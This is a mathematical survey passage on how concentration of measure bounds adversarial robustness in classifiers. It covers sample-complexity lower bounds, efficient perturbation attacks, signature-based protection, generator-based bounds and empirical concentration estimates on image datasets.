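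Uniform random points in the unit cube need a much smaller Euclidean perturbation. The comparison with the Gaussian shows that a length of 4.65/√(2π), or about 1.86, is enough to go from an error of 1% to an adversarial risk of 99% in any dimension. Spread evenly, this length changes each value by 17 brightness levels when n = 784, by 8.5 when n = 3,072 and by 1.2, which would be practically invisible, when n = 150,528. However, the adversary has to move towards the error region, which may depend on only a few coordinates. Changing four values by 0.93 each also gives a length of 1.86, and takes those values almost from black to white.

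An experimenter can exclude such specks by limiting the change in every value, as in the CIFAR-10 attacks with a limit of 8/255. The adversary then loses most of the benefit of high dimension, as the counterexample to Dohmatob's corollary showed. Suppose the inputs are uniform in the cube and a classifier errs exactly when the first value is below 0.01. With the 8/255 limit, the adversary can cause an error only when the first value is below about 0.041, so the adversarial risk is about 4.1% in every dimension. For n = 3,072, changing every value by the full limit gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74. If the adversary could distribute that length freely across the values, every classifier with 1% error would have an adversarial risk of at least 98%. Shafahi and colleagues likewise find that their general bound gives no information for per-value limits below 1 when n is large.

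## What the theorem implies for learning from samples and for efficient attacks

The general theorem applies to any imperfect classifier, however it was obtained. To conclude that robust learning is infeasible, we also need to know how small an error a learner can reach from a realistic number of examples. In a normal Lévy family, if an adversary can move inputs by a fixed fraction of the typical distance, keeping the adversarial risk at or below one half requires an error that is exponentially small in the dimension n. But m random examples will probably include none from a given set of inputs whose probability is far below 1/m, so a learner seems to need exponentially many examples, though this depends on the set of functions it has to choose from.

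### Learning from random examples

Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning formalizes learning from examples. The learner knows a set of functions, the concept class, that contains the true labelling function c, but doesn't know which member is c. It receives m independent random inputs with their correct labels and outputs a classifier h. The learner succeeds if h has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples. The sample complexity is the smallest m that is enough for every c in the class.

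In 2019, Diochnos and colleagues studied a robust version that requires the adversarial risk to be at most ε. They use the error-region definition, so c itself has adversarial risk zero, and the only question is how many examples the learner needs to find an answer that meets the bound. They also fix the distribution of inputs in advance, which makes the learner's task easier and therefore the negative result stronger.

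The lower bound requires the inputs to form a normal Lévy family and the concept class to contain pairs of functions that disagree on small fractions of the inputs, down to exponentially small ones. Half-spaces through the centre of a Gaussian distribution meet the second condition, because rotating the boundary slightly changes few labels. So do rules that output "yes" exactly when certain bits are all 1. On uniformly random strings, adding a kth bit to a rule that requires k − 1 bits changes the output with probability 2^(−k).

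The proof takes two functions, c1 and c2, that disagree on a set of probability 1/(100m). With probability at least 99%, none of the m examples falls in this set, and the learner then outputs the same h whichever function is true. At each point of the set, h disagrees with c1 or c2, so its error is at least 1/(200m) for at least one of them. If we choose the true function by tossing a fair coin, the learner's error is this large with probability at least 49.5%, so the same is true for at least one of the two functions. Because the space is concentrated, even this small error leads to a large adversarial risk.

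If the inputs are Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions and the learner sees a million examples, the argument gives an error of at least 5 × 10⁻⁹. A budget of 5.73 then raises the adversarial risk to at least 50%, and a budget of 8.06, about 6% of the typical distance between two inputs, raises it to at least 99%. With a million times more data, these budgets increase only to 7.74 and 10.07. To keep the risk at most 50% against a budget of 10% of the typical distance, a learner would need more than 10⁴² examples.

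In Hamming distance, or any other unit in which typical distances are of order n, the bound is

m ≥ 2^(Ω(b²/n)),

where Ω hides a constant factor. This is exponential in n when b is a small fixed fraction of n, and it exceeds every polynomial when b is √n·(log n)². At b = √n it gives no information. Diochnos and colleagues summarize the result as an exponential lower bound for sublinear perturbations, meaning budgets that grow more slowly than n. The summary is accurate for a learner that must withstand every such budget, but for any single sublinear budget the bound itself is less than exponential.

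For half-spaces through the centre, the same proof shows that any learner given too few examples fails on at least half of all possible targets. The bound holds even if the learner only has to keep its adversarial risk at or below 90% with probability 51%.

### Exact learning and thin error regions

The condition on the concept class is necessary. A parity function indicates whether the number of 1s among a chosen set of bits is odd, and any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all n-bit strings. With n + 10 random examples, the learner can identify the correct function with probability above 99.9%. The learner then makes no mistakes, so its adversarial risk is zero at every budget, even though random strings are a standard example of a concentrated space. Concentration therefore makes robust learning infeasible only when the learner cannot feasibly find the true function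 exactly.

For half-spaces, the general bound understates the learner's difficulty. Suppose the learned boundary is a slightly rotated copy of the true one. The errors lie in two thin wedges between the boundaries, and the whole true boundary lies along the wedges' edges. An adversary that can move inputs by a distance b can therefore cause an error on any input within b of the true boundary. Under the standard Gaussian, the adversarial risk is at least 2Φ(b) − 1, however small the angle between the boundaries. At b = 2.58 this bound is 99% in every dimension, and more examples do not reduce it until the learner finds the boundary exactly. Diochnos and colleagues remark that if the half-spaces' parameters can be arbitrary real numbers, robust learning becomes impossible rather than just requiring many examples. With finite precision there are only finitely many half-spaces, and enough data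 will identify the right one.

These errors are much less alarming than labelling a cat as a dog, because the adversary can cause them only by pushing the input right up to the true boundary, where a slightly larger push would change its correct label.

### Why other definitions need fewer examples

Attias, Bubeck, Montasser and their respective colleagues proved much smaller sample bounds for the corrupted-instance definition, in which the prediction at the perturbed input must match the original input's true label. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, note that the bound of Montasser and colleagues can be exponential in the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The number of extra samples needed for robustness is therefore not polynomial in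 all of these results, although Diochnos and colleagues describe it that way.

Training data are more informative under the corrupted-instance definition. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that a labelled example is enough to determine whether a perturbation of it causes a corrupted-instance error. Under the error-region definition, the learner would also need the true labels of all nearby inputs, which the training set does not contain.

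The two kinds of result also use different standards for success. The corrupted-instance bounds typically guarantee a risk close to that of the best available classifier, which may be high. For Gaussian inputs and a budget of 2.58, the true half-space has a corrupted-instance risk of 99%, because the adversary can push almost every input across the boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a risk of only 50%. Under the error-region definition, the true half-space has zero risk, so a learner has to approach zero.

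If no perturbation within the budget changes a true label, the two definitions agree, and the smaller sample bounds apply to both. This does not contradict the exponential bound, because a space in which common classes keep their labels under these perturbations cannot be strongly concentrated at that budget, as the frog example showed.

Efficient robust learning is possible for Gaussian inputs when the budget b is small. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) assumes that, for every b, an input lies within distance b of the true labelling function's decision boundary with probability at most K·b. Its algorithm then finds a classifier with corrupted-instance risk of order K·b. The error-region risk has the same order, because an adversary can cause an error only by crossing the true boundary or by causing a corrupted-instance error. For half-spaces K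 is about 0.8, so the bound is vacuous at budgets much above 1, while the concentration argument turns an error of 1% into a risk of 50% only at a budget of 2.33. The running time is n raised to a power of order 1/b², up to logarithmic factors, so at b = 0.1 the exponent is of order 100.

### The threshold for conjunctions

An adversary may defeat a learner with far fewer than √n flips. Gourdeau and colleagues showed this in 2019 for monotone conjunctions, the rules that answer "yes" if certain bits are all 1. On uniformly random strings, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn them robustly if the adversary can flip O(log n) bits, but not if the number of flips grows faster than log n.

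Suppose the strings have 10,000 bits, the learner sees a million examples, and two rules each require 30 bits to be one, with no bits in common. As in the earlier FIND-S example, the learner almost certainly sees only "no" under either rule, so it cannot tell them apart. More than half of all strings contain at least 15 of the 30 ones that a given rule requires. On these strings, the adversary can use 15 flips to satisfy that rule without satisfying the other. Any classifier mislabels the altered string under one of the two rules, so its adversarial risk is about 25% or more for at least one of them. With 23 flips, the adversary can do this on nearly every string, which raises the lower bound on the risk to about 50%. The general concentration argument needs about 290 flips to guarantee a risk of 50% after a million examples.

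The difference arises because concentration bounds describe the sets whose enlargements grow most slowly. The set of strings that satisfy a 30-bit rule has tiny probability, but its enlargements grow much faster than those of a Hamming ball of equal measure.

An adversary limited to about log n flips fails whether the rule is short or long. If the rule requires few bits, a polynomial number of examples includes enough positive ones to identify it exactly. If it requires many, a typical string lacks about half of them, and log n flips cannot supply the rest. In their 2022 paper, Gourdeau and colleagues extended the positive result to decision lists, which apply tests in order and return the answer attached to the first that succeeds. The polynomial number of examples can still be very large. Even for conjunctions on uniformly random strings, the proof requires an ordinary error below n⁻⁴,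 which for 10,000 bits means about 10¹⁶ examples.

The same paper proves that the sample complexity for conjunctions is at least exponential in the number of flips b. The bound from concentration, 2^(Ω(b²/n)), becomes informative only once b reaches about √n.

If the input distribution is unknown and can be arbitrary, an adversary can defeat the learner by flipping a single bit. Suppose the first two bits are always equal in the data, and the true label is one of them. The learner cannot tell which one from any number of examples. Flipping either bit makes the two differ, so any classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 50% for one of the two possible labelling functions. Gourdeau and colleagues extended this argument to every concept class except those consisting of a single function or of two functions that disagree everywhere.

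These lower bounds apply to learners that receive only random examples. A learner that can also ask for the label of any string can find a monotone conjunction exactly with n questions. Each question changes one bit of the all-ones string to 0, and the answer is "no" exactly when the conjunction requires that bit. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) shows that asking for the labels of strings near the training examples does not raise the threshold for conjunctions. But a learner can robustly learn conjunctions and half-spaces if it can ask whether a classifier is correct everywhere within the budget of a training example.

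### Finding the nearby error

So far the adversary has had unlimited computing power. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gave the first polynomial-time attack that works for every classifier on strings of n independent entries, with distance measured by the number of changed entries. The adversary must be able to draw random inputs and get both the classifier's output and the true label for any string.

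The attack goes through the entries in order and tracks the probability p of landing in the error region if we keep the entries chosen so far and draw the rest at random. At the start p equals the error ε, and at the end it is either 0 or 1. The attack estimates p by drawing many random completions and counting the errors. It changes the current entry if another value would raise p by at least a threshold λ, or if the present value would lower p by at least λ.

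Each change raises p by at least λ on average, and p cannot exceed 1, so the expected number of changes is at most 1/λ. The unchanged entries move p up and down by a total of about λ·√n, which must stay below ε, or p may fall to 0 before the attack succeeds. So the threshold λ must be about ε/√n, and the attack makes about √n/ε changes.

The bound on the average number of changes is (2/ε)·√(n·ln(2/(1−ρ))), where ε is the error and ρ is the adversarial risk that the attack has to reach. It grows in proportion to 1/ε. For ε = 1% and ρ = 99%, it is about 460·√n, which is more than the string's length n until n exceeds about 212,000.

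Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, removed this weakness by measuring changes in p as ratios. Their attack changes an entry if another value would multiply p by at least e^λ, or if the present value would divide p by at least that factor. Under this rule p never falls to 0, so an adversary who knew p exactly would always reach an error. To count the changes, we can follow ln(1/p), which starts at ln(1/ε) and ends at 0. Each change lowers it by at least λ on average, while random variation raises it by at most λ²/2 per entry. If N is the expected number of changes, then

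λ·N − n·λ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε).

The best choice of λ gives N ≤ √(2n·ln(1/ε)). For an error of 1%, this bound is 3.03·√n, or 303 changes in a string of 10,000 entries. Talagrand's inequality guarantees that an error exists within the same distance of 99% of inputs. A feasible attack can therefore find an error within a constant factor of the distance that concentration guarantees.

A real adversary has to estimate p, which is difficult when p is very small. The practical version of the attack stops if p falls below a certain value, and Etesami and colleagues prove that this rarely happens. The running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/γ, where γ is the share of inputs on which the attack may fail. But when p is 1%, estimating it to within 1% of its value takes about a million random completions. If p stayed that low, attacking a string of 10,000 bits would take about 20 billion completions and the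 true label of each, which for photographs would mean asking people to label billions of pictures.

Small random changes rarely reach the error region, as the earlier Gaussian example showed. Etesami and colleagues proved that, for some error regions, any attack that chooses all its queries in advance or queries only strings within the budget needs exponentially many queries. Their own attack avoids this limit because most of its random completions are far from the original string.

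They also extended the attack to Gaussian inputs, measuring distance by the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates, by representing each coordinate as the number of ones in a block of n random bits. The same argument applies to tampering with training sets because m independent examples also form a product space. Replacing about √m of them with other correctly labelled examples can make an unlikely failure of the learner almost certain.

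### Protection by computational hardness

These attacks need independent entries. Without independence, errors can exist near most inputs and still be infeasible to find. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) constructed such a case with digital signatures in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. A signature is a short string that the holder of a secret key can compute from a message and anyone can check with the matching public key.

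The construction starts with any classifier that is vulnerable to small perturbations. Each input x comes with the public key and a signature of x. An error-correcting code protects the key, so the adversary cannot replace it without changing many bits. The new classifier checks the signature and reports tampering if it is invalid. Otherwise it gives the old classifier's answer for x.

To cause an undetected error, the adversary has to change x and supply a valid signature for the new version. With unlimited time, it can try every signature, and since signatures are short, the total change remains small. A polynomial-time adversary cannot find a valid signature unless it breaks the signature scheme. Against such an adversary, the new classifier's risk is almost exactly the old classifier's ordinary error, even when the adversary's budget is proportional to the length of the encoded key.

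Some classifiers must output a label even when an input looks suspicious. For these, Garg and colleagues attach many copies of a signature to each input, valid for "yes" inputs and invalid for "no" inputs, and the classifier answers "yes" if any copy is valid. An adversary would have to damage every copy to turn a "yes" into a "no", which takes more changes than it is allowed, but it can turn a "no" into a "yes" by forging one signature. An adversary with unlimited computation therefore succeeds on half of all inputs, while a polynomial-time adversary almost never succeeds.

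Both results use the corrupted-instance definition. If a string's true label is "yes" exactly when the string contains a valid signature, the second classifier is always correct, and the concentration theorem does not apply to it.

Garg and colleagues prove that particular classifiers are vulnerable to unlimited attackers, and a corollary extends this to any classifier that a polynomial-time learner produces. They do not rule out a robust classifier that no efficient learner can find. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) therefore overstates the result when it describes their construction as one in which no classifier is robust against such attackers.

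The corollary relies on problems that are computationally hard for the learner. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example. They start with any problem that is hard to learn, write each input bit 2k + 1 times and append the correct label as a final bit. An ordinary learner can read the label from the final bit. An adversary with k flips can change that bit but not the majority in any block of copies, so a robust learner has to solve the original hard problem.

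Garg and colleagues leave open whether a natural problem such as image classification could offer the same protection against attackers, but they show that any such protection requires a computationally hard problem. When inputs are easy to generate and distances are easy to check, the search for an adversarial example can be written as a logical formula whose solutions are the successful perturbations. If adversaries with unlimited computation succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones, we can generate formulas that almost always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve. Proving that such a gap exists, without assuming that some other problem is hard, would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

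## Data generated from a concentrated latent space

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so we cannot calculate its concentration function. We can get around this with a generative model, which is a function g (usually a neural network) that turns a random "latent" vector z into an image g(z). The latent vector normally has a standard Gaussian distribution, whose concentration function we know exactly. If g does not stretch distances too much, the generated images inherit this concentration.

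### The transfer rule

Suppose g stretches distances by at most a factor L, so that g(z) and g(z′) are never more than L times as far apart as z and z′. Let A be a set of images with probability at least 1/2, and let B be the set of latent vectors that g maps into A. B has the same probability as A. Any latent vector within b/L of B produces an image within b of A, so A_b has at least the probability of the (b/L)-enlargement of B. Hence

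α_images(b) ≤ α_latent(b/L).

The argument works for sets of any measure. With Gaussian latent vectors, a classifier with error ε on the generated images therefore has an adversarial risk of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) + b/L).

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) prove this inequality in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* and point out that it includes neither the number of latent coordinates nor the number of pixels. The earlier bound for the unit cube is the special case L = 1/√(2π).

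A budget of 4.65·L is enough to turn an error of 1% into an adversarial risk of 99%. Whether this budget is small depends on how L compares with the typical distance between two images. A single strongly stretched direction can make the bound useless, as with a Gaussian distribution with unequal variances.

### One generator for all images

Fawzi and colleagues used the rule to bound the perturbation needed to change a classifier's prediction. They scaled the images so that their average length equals that of the latent vectors, which is about √d for d latent coordinates. If no single label is assigned to more than half of the images, a perturbation of length 2L is enough to change the prediction for at least 83% of them. This perturbation is small compared with the average image only if L is much smaller than √d.

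More classes make the adversary's task easier. With ten equally common labels, a latent step of 0.16 is enough to change a quarter of the predictions, whatever the classifier. For d = 100, this is 1.6% of the typical latent length. (In the paper's simplified formula for equally common classes, one exponent contains the image distance where the proof gives the latent distance.)

To obtain limits for images, Fawzi and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They used 100 latent coordinates and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). To estimate the stretching, they drew 100 latent vectors and searched near each one for the vector whose image moved farthest. This search can miss the largest movement, which would make the limits too small.

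According to these estimates, perturbations no longer than 36% of the typical image length can change any classifier's prediction on at least a quarter of the generated SVHN images. For CIFAR-10, the figure is 10%. Classifiers from 2018 were far more fragile than this, so concentration, as measured here, explains little of their fragility. On the CIFAR-10 images, perturbations of 0.2% of the typical length were enough to change a quarter of an adversarially trained network's predictions, and about 0.02% was enough for ordinary networks.

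The trained networks did better when the perturbed image had to be one the generator could produce, and the figure for the adversarially trained network rose from 0.2% to 0.8%. Fawzi and colleagues proved that a classifier that gives every image the label of the nearest generated image can keep at least half of this larger distance when perturbations are unrestricted. Finding that nearest image may be difficult in practice.

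They also showed that different classifiers share adversarial perturbations. If two classifiers disagree on at most 2% of images and neither gives any label to more than 48%, then at least 94% of images each have a perturbation of length 3L that changes both predictions.

Because the bounds also apply to human labels, Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if small perturbations do not fool people, a smooth generator with many latent coordinates cannot describe natural images. This is the earlier conflict between concentration and stable labels, stated as a condition on the generator.

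### Why separated classes require a large L

Suppose a generator produces two equally common classes whose images are at least D apart, and let s be the share of images that belong to neither. The latent vectors of the two classes are then at least D/L apart. If we enlarge the latent region of the first class by D/L, it still does not overlap the second, so its measure is at most (1 + s)/2. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, this measure is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − s)/2) + D/L). Combining the two bounds gives

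s ≥ 2Φ(D/(2L)) − 1.

If L = D, at least 38% of the images lie between the classes. To keep this share below 1%, L must be about 40 times D. The transfer rule then requires a budget of 186·D to go from an error of 1% to a risk of 99%, although the gap between the classes may be only D. The rule therefore cannot show that small perturbations cause errors when a single generator separates its classes well, because such a generator is too steep.

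The share of generated data that falls between classes grows with the number of classes. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues, 2022) shows that for m equally common classes, this share is at least of order √(ln m)·D/L when L is large.

Two overlapping Gaussian clusters require a steep generator even though there is no empty gap between them. Salmona and colleagues prove that L must be at least exp(D²/8) for clusters of standard deviation 1 whose centres are D apart. In the earlier example, D = 6, so L is at least 90 and the transfer rule gives a budget of at least 419. But the half-space of measure 1% on the far side of one cluster has to be enlarged by only about 10.1 to cover 99% of the distribution. The rule is weak here because L depends on the steepest part of the generator, which stretches a thin layer of latent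 vectors across the sparse region between the clusters.

Salmona and colleagues also trained generators on two one-dimensional clusters with centres 20 apart. A variational autoencoder, another common kind of generator, put many samples between the clusters, while a GAN missed parts of the distribution. A diffusion model, which applies its network many times, reproduced both clusters with few samples between them. Its network can have a modest stretching factor because applying it repeatedly can produce a much larger one.

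### One generator for each class

A conditional generator has a separate map g_i for each class i, so it need not produce any images between classes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, applied the transfer rule to each class separately. If class i has probability p_i, the classifier's error on it is ε_i and g_i stretches distances by at most L_i, the adversarial risk is at least

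Σ p_i·Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε_i) + b/L_i).

The stretching limit can fail near a small share δ of latent vectors if δ is subtracted from the bound. A few exceptionally steep places therefore don't determine L.

They tested the bound on handwritten digits from a conditional GAN trained on MNIST, and on small photographs in ten ImageNet classes from BigGAN, a larger conditional model. They also trained robust classifiers on the generated images. The table shows the accuracy of the best of these classifiers under attack, with attack budgets measured in Euclidean distance.

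| Generated images | Budget | Limit from the bound | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Digits | 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| Digits | 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| Photographs | 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| Photographs | 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| Photographs | 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

The limits assume an error of 1.5% on digits and 15% on photographs. At budget 3, concentration forces the risk on photographs up only from 15% to 20%, while attacks on the best classifier succeeded 72% of the time. The limits also assume the same error in every class. If the mistakes can instead fall in as few classes as possible, as with the classifier that is wrong on every frog, the limit of 80% rises to about 84%.

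These limits correspond to largest stretching factors of about 11 for digits and 15 for photographs. Zhang and colleagues estimated these factors by comparing each of 1,000 latent vectors with 2,000 random neighbours, which they acknowledge gives an underestimate. The error could be large. If a map stretches only one of 100 latent directions, the largest stretch among 2,000 random directions will typically be about a third of the true factor. With L three times as large, the limit for photographs at budget 3 would be 83.5%, even farther from what the classifiers achieved.

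For comparison, a single generator for all ten digits had an estimated factor of 27. Zhang and colleagues report that this makes Fawzi and colleagues' bound vacuous for budgets below 3. That is true of the simplified formula, but the full formula still implies that about 18% of predictions can change at budget 3 if the ten labels are equally common.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable does not apply to real image distributions. A high upper limit on robustness cannot establish this by itself, because there may be no classifier that reaches it. Attacks restricted to images the generator can produce provide better evidence. The same classifiers resisted these attacks much more often than unrestricted ones, and on photographs they came close to the limit. A classifier that made the same mistakes on generated images and labelled everything else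 correctly would be as robust against unrestricted attacks as these classifiers were against restricted ones. However, the restricted search is a difficult optimization problem and may have missed some errors.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from Gaussian noise and removes it gradually over many steps. *Learning Single Index Models with Diffusion Priors* (2025) shows that a standard deterministic sampler as a whole has a finite stretching factor if its network does. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, extend this to samplers that add fresh noise at each step by treating that noise as extra latent coordinates. The outputs then have Gaussian-type tails.

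The difficulty is that the factor can be very large, because these arguments multiply the factors of the separate steps. If each of 256 steps could stretch distances by 2%, the product would be about 159. At 10% per step, it would be about 4 × 10¹⁰.

Ghane, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models*, avoid this growth by assuming that, with very high probability, no step stretches distances. They obtain Gaussian-type concentration for each class, apart from a small additional failure probability. They state that they have not proved the assumption, but as evidence they show that each step of a model trained on 64 × 64 ImageNet pictures shortens the image vectors. However, a map can shorten vectors and still move nearby points further apart. Rounding towards zero, for instance, never increases a number's size, but it sends 0.99 to 0 and 1.01 to 1.

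The bound printed by Ghane and colleagues also omits the scale of the starting noise, which has standard deviation 80 in their experiments. With this factor included, and assuming only that the steps do not increase distances, the bound guarantees a rise from 1% to 99% only at a budget of 372. If colour values run from −1 to 1, however, no two pictures of this size are more than 222 apart, so the steps would have to shrink distances considerably for the bound to be informative. They did find that pairs of random starting points ended up much closer together, but the bound depends on the worst pairs.

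Their measurements of the generated images suggest a limit that would remain even with a better estimate of L. Within each class, the ith largest variance falls roughly as i^(−a), with a between 1 and 1.4. If this pattern held for all 12,288 directions, the total variance would be only 3 to 10 times the largest. For a Gaussian distribution with these variances, the budget needed to go from 1% to 99% is between 1.0 and 1.9 times the typical distance between two images of the same class, which is far too large to count as a small perturbation.

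Stéphanovitch (2026), in *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, proves a bound on L instead of assuming one, and the bound does not depend on the dimension. It applies to the exact flow from Gaussian noise to the data, which a trained model only approximates. The data must have a density of the form exp(−u + a), where u is convex, with a second derivative of at least some fixed positive constant in every direction, and a satisfies |a(x) − a(y)| ≤ K·‖x − y‖^β for some β between 0 and 1.

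The assumptions exclude classes with empty space between them, because the set where the density is positive must be convex. They allow two overlapping Gaussian clusters, for which β = 1 and K = D/2, but the bound on L grows exponentially with the parameters. The result of Salmona and colleagues shows that L must be at least exp(K²/2) for these clusters, so some such growth is unavoidable.

### Generated and natural images

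A generator only approximates the real distribution. Fawzi and colleagues account for the difference with δ, the Wasserstein distance between the generated and real distributions, which here uses the average distance that probability mass moves instead of the root mean square. If a classifier predicts ten labels equally often, the average distance to a change of prediction is at most 0.47·L for generated images and at most 0.47·L + δ for real ones.

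No such correction works for small error regions. Suppose 1% of real photographs form a group far from all the others, and the generator never produces anything like them. The Wasserstein distance can still be modest because the group is small. But a classifier that misclassifies exactly this group has an error of 1%, and its adversarial risk stays at 1% until the budget is large enough to cross the gap. A calculation from the generated images would miss this possibility.

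Generators lose rare cases. Tam and Dunson trained a GAN and a diffusion model on samples from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. Both reproduced the centre well but none of the extreme values. A GAN trained on stock-market returns likewise produced too few large movements.

It is unclear whether photographs form separated groups. Issenhuth and colleagues argue that common image datasets do. They represented the images with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and divided them into clusters with k-means. A linear classifier could then identify the clusters with 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence of gaps, because k-means assigns each point to the nearest centre, which produces clusters with linear boundaries even when the data has no gaps. Salmona and colleagues consider the question open. They suggest that the success of single generators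 on portraits may mean that images of faces, at least, do not form well-separated groups.

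## Estimates of concentration in image datasets

Estimates of concentration from generative models apply only to the images those models produce. Researchers have also used photographs directly to estimate h(ε, b), the smallest measure that a set of measure at least ε can have after enlargement by b. These estimates bound h from above, so they can show that a dataset is not concentrated but cannot show that it is. The transfer rule for generators bounds h from below.

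### Searching for a slow-growing set

We don't know the probability of a given set of photographs, or which set grows most slowly when enlarged. Mahloujifar and colleagues (2019) estimated a set's probability as the share of sampled pictures that lie in it, so a set containing 500 of 10,000 pictures has an estimated probability of 5%. They estimated the probability of its enlargement as the share of sampled pictures within distance b of the set.

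This would fail if we searched among all possible sets. Suppose no two sampled pictures lie within distance b of each other. A set containing only 500 of these pictures covers 5% of the sample, and still does after we enlarge it by b. The same would happen with points from a strongly concentrated distribution, so the result would not show whether the pictures' distribution is concentrated. We therefore have to search within a family G of simple sets, such as boxes or half-spaces, which cannot pick out individual pictures so freely.

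Let h_G(ε, b) be the smallest measure of the b-enlargement of any set in G with measure at least ε, and let ĥ_G(ε, b) be the same quantity computed from the sample. If the sample share of every set in G, and of every enlarged set, is within δ of its true measure, then

h_G(ε − δ, b) − δ ≤ ĥ_G(ε, b) ≤ h_G(ε + δ, b) + δ.

The condition holds with high probability when the sample is large and neither the sets nor their enlargements are too complex. Simple sets can have complex enlargements, so both need checking. Mahloujifar and colleagues also tried regions defined by neural networks, for which they had no such guarantee. For these regions, the results on the images used in the search differed greatly from those on new images.

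When the adversary's budget limits the change in each colour value, they used regions consisting of everything outside T boxes. With enough boxes, such regions can approximate any set. They proved that ĥ_G(ε, b) converges to h(ε, b) with probability 1 as T grows if the sample contains at least T⁴ pictures, the distribution satisfies a regularity condition, and h is continuous in ε at the chosen value. For Euclidean distance, unions of T balls have the same property.

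The theorem describes a limit and does not bound the error of any particular estimate. One of the CIFAR-10 experiments uses T = 40, which makes T⁴ 2.56 million, but the dataset has only 60,000 images. The theorem also assumes that we can find the best region in the family, which is a hard combinatorial problem.

### Modelling, sampling and optimization errors

Prescott and colleagues divide the difference between the estimate and the true h into three errors. A modelling error occurs if the slowest-growing set does not belong to G, and an optimization error occurs if the search misses the best set in G. Both make the estimate too high, because the search then finds only sets that grow at least as fast as the slowest-growing one. The sampling error comes from using a finite number of images and can make the estimate too high or too low. A larger G reduces the modelling error but tends to increase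 the other two.

A search can also make the estimate too low by overfitting the sample. To prevent this, we can measure the final region on pictures that the search did not use. If the region is fixed beforehand, an estimate of 6% from 30,000 new pictures has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. Apart from this uncertainty, the result is an upper bound on h, even if the search was poor. Subtracting this bound from 1 gives a lower bound on the intrinsic robustness, 1 − h.

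### Boxes around clusters

Mahloujifar and colleagues designed their search to keep the error region away from dense clusters of images, because a region that contains part of a cluster soon covers the rest as it expands. The algorithm ranks images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, divides those with the shortest distances into T clusters and encloses each cluster in a box. The error region is everything outside the boxes, and the algorithm adjusts the number of clustered images until this region has the required measure.

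On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, enlarging a region that contained 5.94% of the test pictures raised its share to 18.13%. The enlarged region contained only 13.69% of the pictures used in the search, so the search had partly overfitted to those pictures. Mahloujifar and colleagues also used the test pictures to choose T, which may make even the test figure slightly too low.

A robust classifier trained by Madry and colleagues had an error of 12.70%, and attacks succeeded on 52.96% of pictures. By comparison, a box region with a measure of 14.22% grew to only 29.21%. Concentration therefore could not explain the classifier's failure rate, even if the search for such regions had found the slowest-growing one.

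For the handwritten digits of MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the two figures were much closer. A region containing 1.35% of the digits grew to 8.28%, while attacks succeeded on 10.70% of digits for a classifier with an error of 1.20%. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that this classifier was close to the limit that concentration places on robustness, but a better search later found regions that grow much more slowly.

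### Half-spaces

Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces instead. A half-space contains all pictures for which a weighted sum of the colour values is at most a fixed threshold. An adversary who can change each value by up to b can change the sum by at most b·‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The enlargement is therefore another half-space with a higher threshold, and the pictures in it are easy to count.

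A half-space grows slowly if the weighted sum varies widely between pictures while ‖w‖₁ is small. Prescott and colleagues took as candidates the principal components of the data, the directions of greatest variance, and raised their weights to various powers. Higher powers concentrate the weight on fewer colour values.

The table shows how much the regions from each method grew on test pictures. Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing.

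| Dataset | Limit per value | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 6.05% → 13.66% | 5.22% → 5.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

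A half-space containing 5.22% of the CIFAR-10 images contained 6.28% after it was enlarged by 8/255. An enlarged set cannot be smaller than the original, so h at this error must lie between about 5.2% and 6.3%. The intrinsic robustness is therefore at least 93.7%.

Prescott and colleagues tested both methods on 30,000 points from a standard Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions, where the exact minimum is known. With a budget of 1 per coordinate, a set of measure 50% must grow to at least 84.13%. The half-space search found one that grew to 84.18%, while every region the box search found grew to cover all the points. For a set of measure 5%, the true minimum is 25.95%. The half-space search gave 26.37% and the box search gave 89.75%, so the box method can greatly overestimate concentration.

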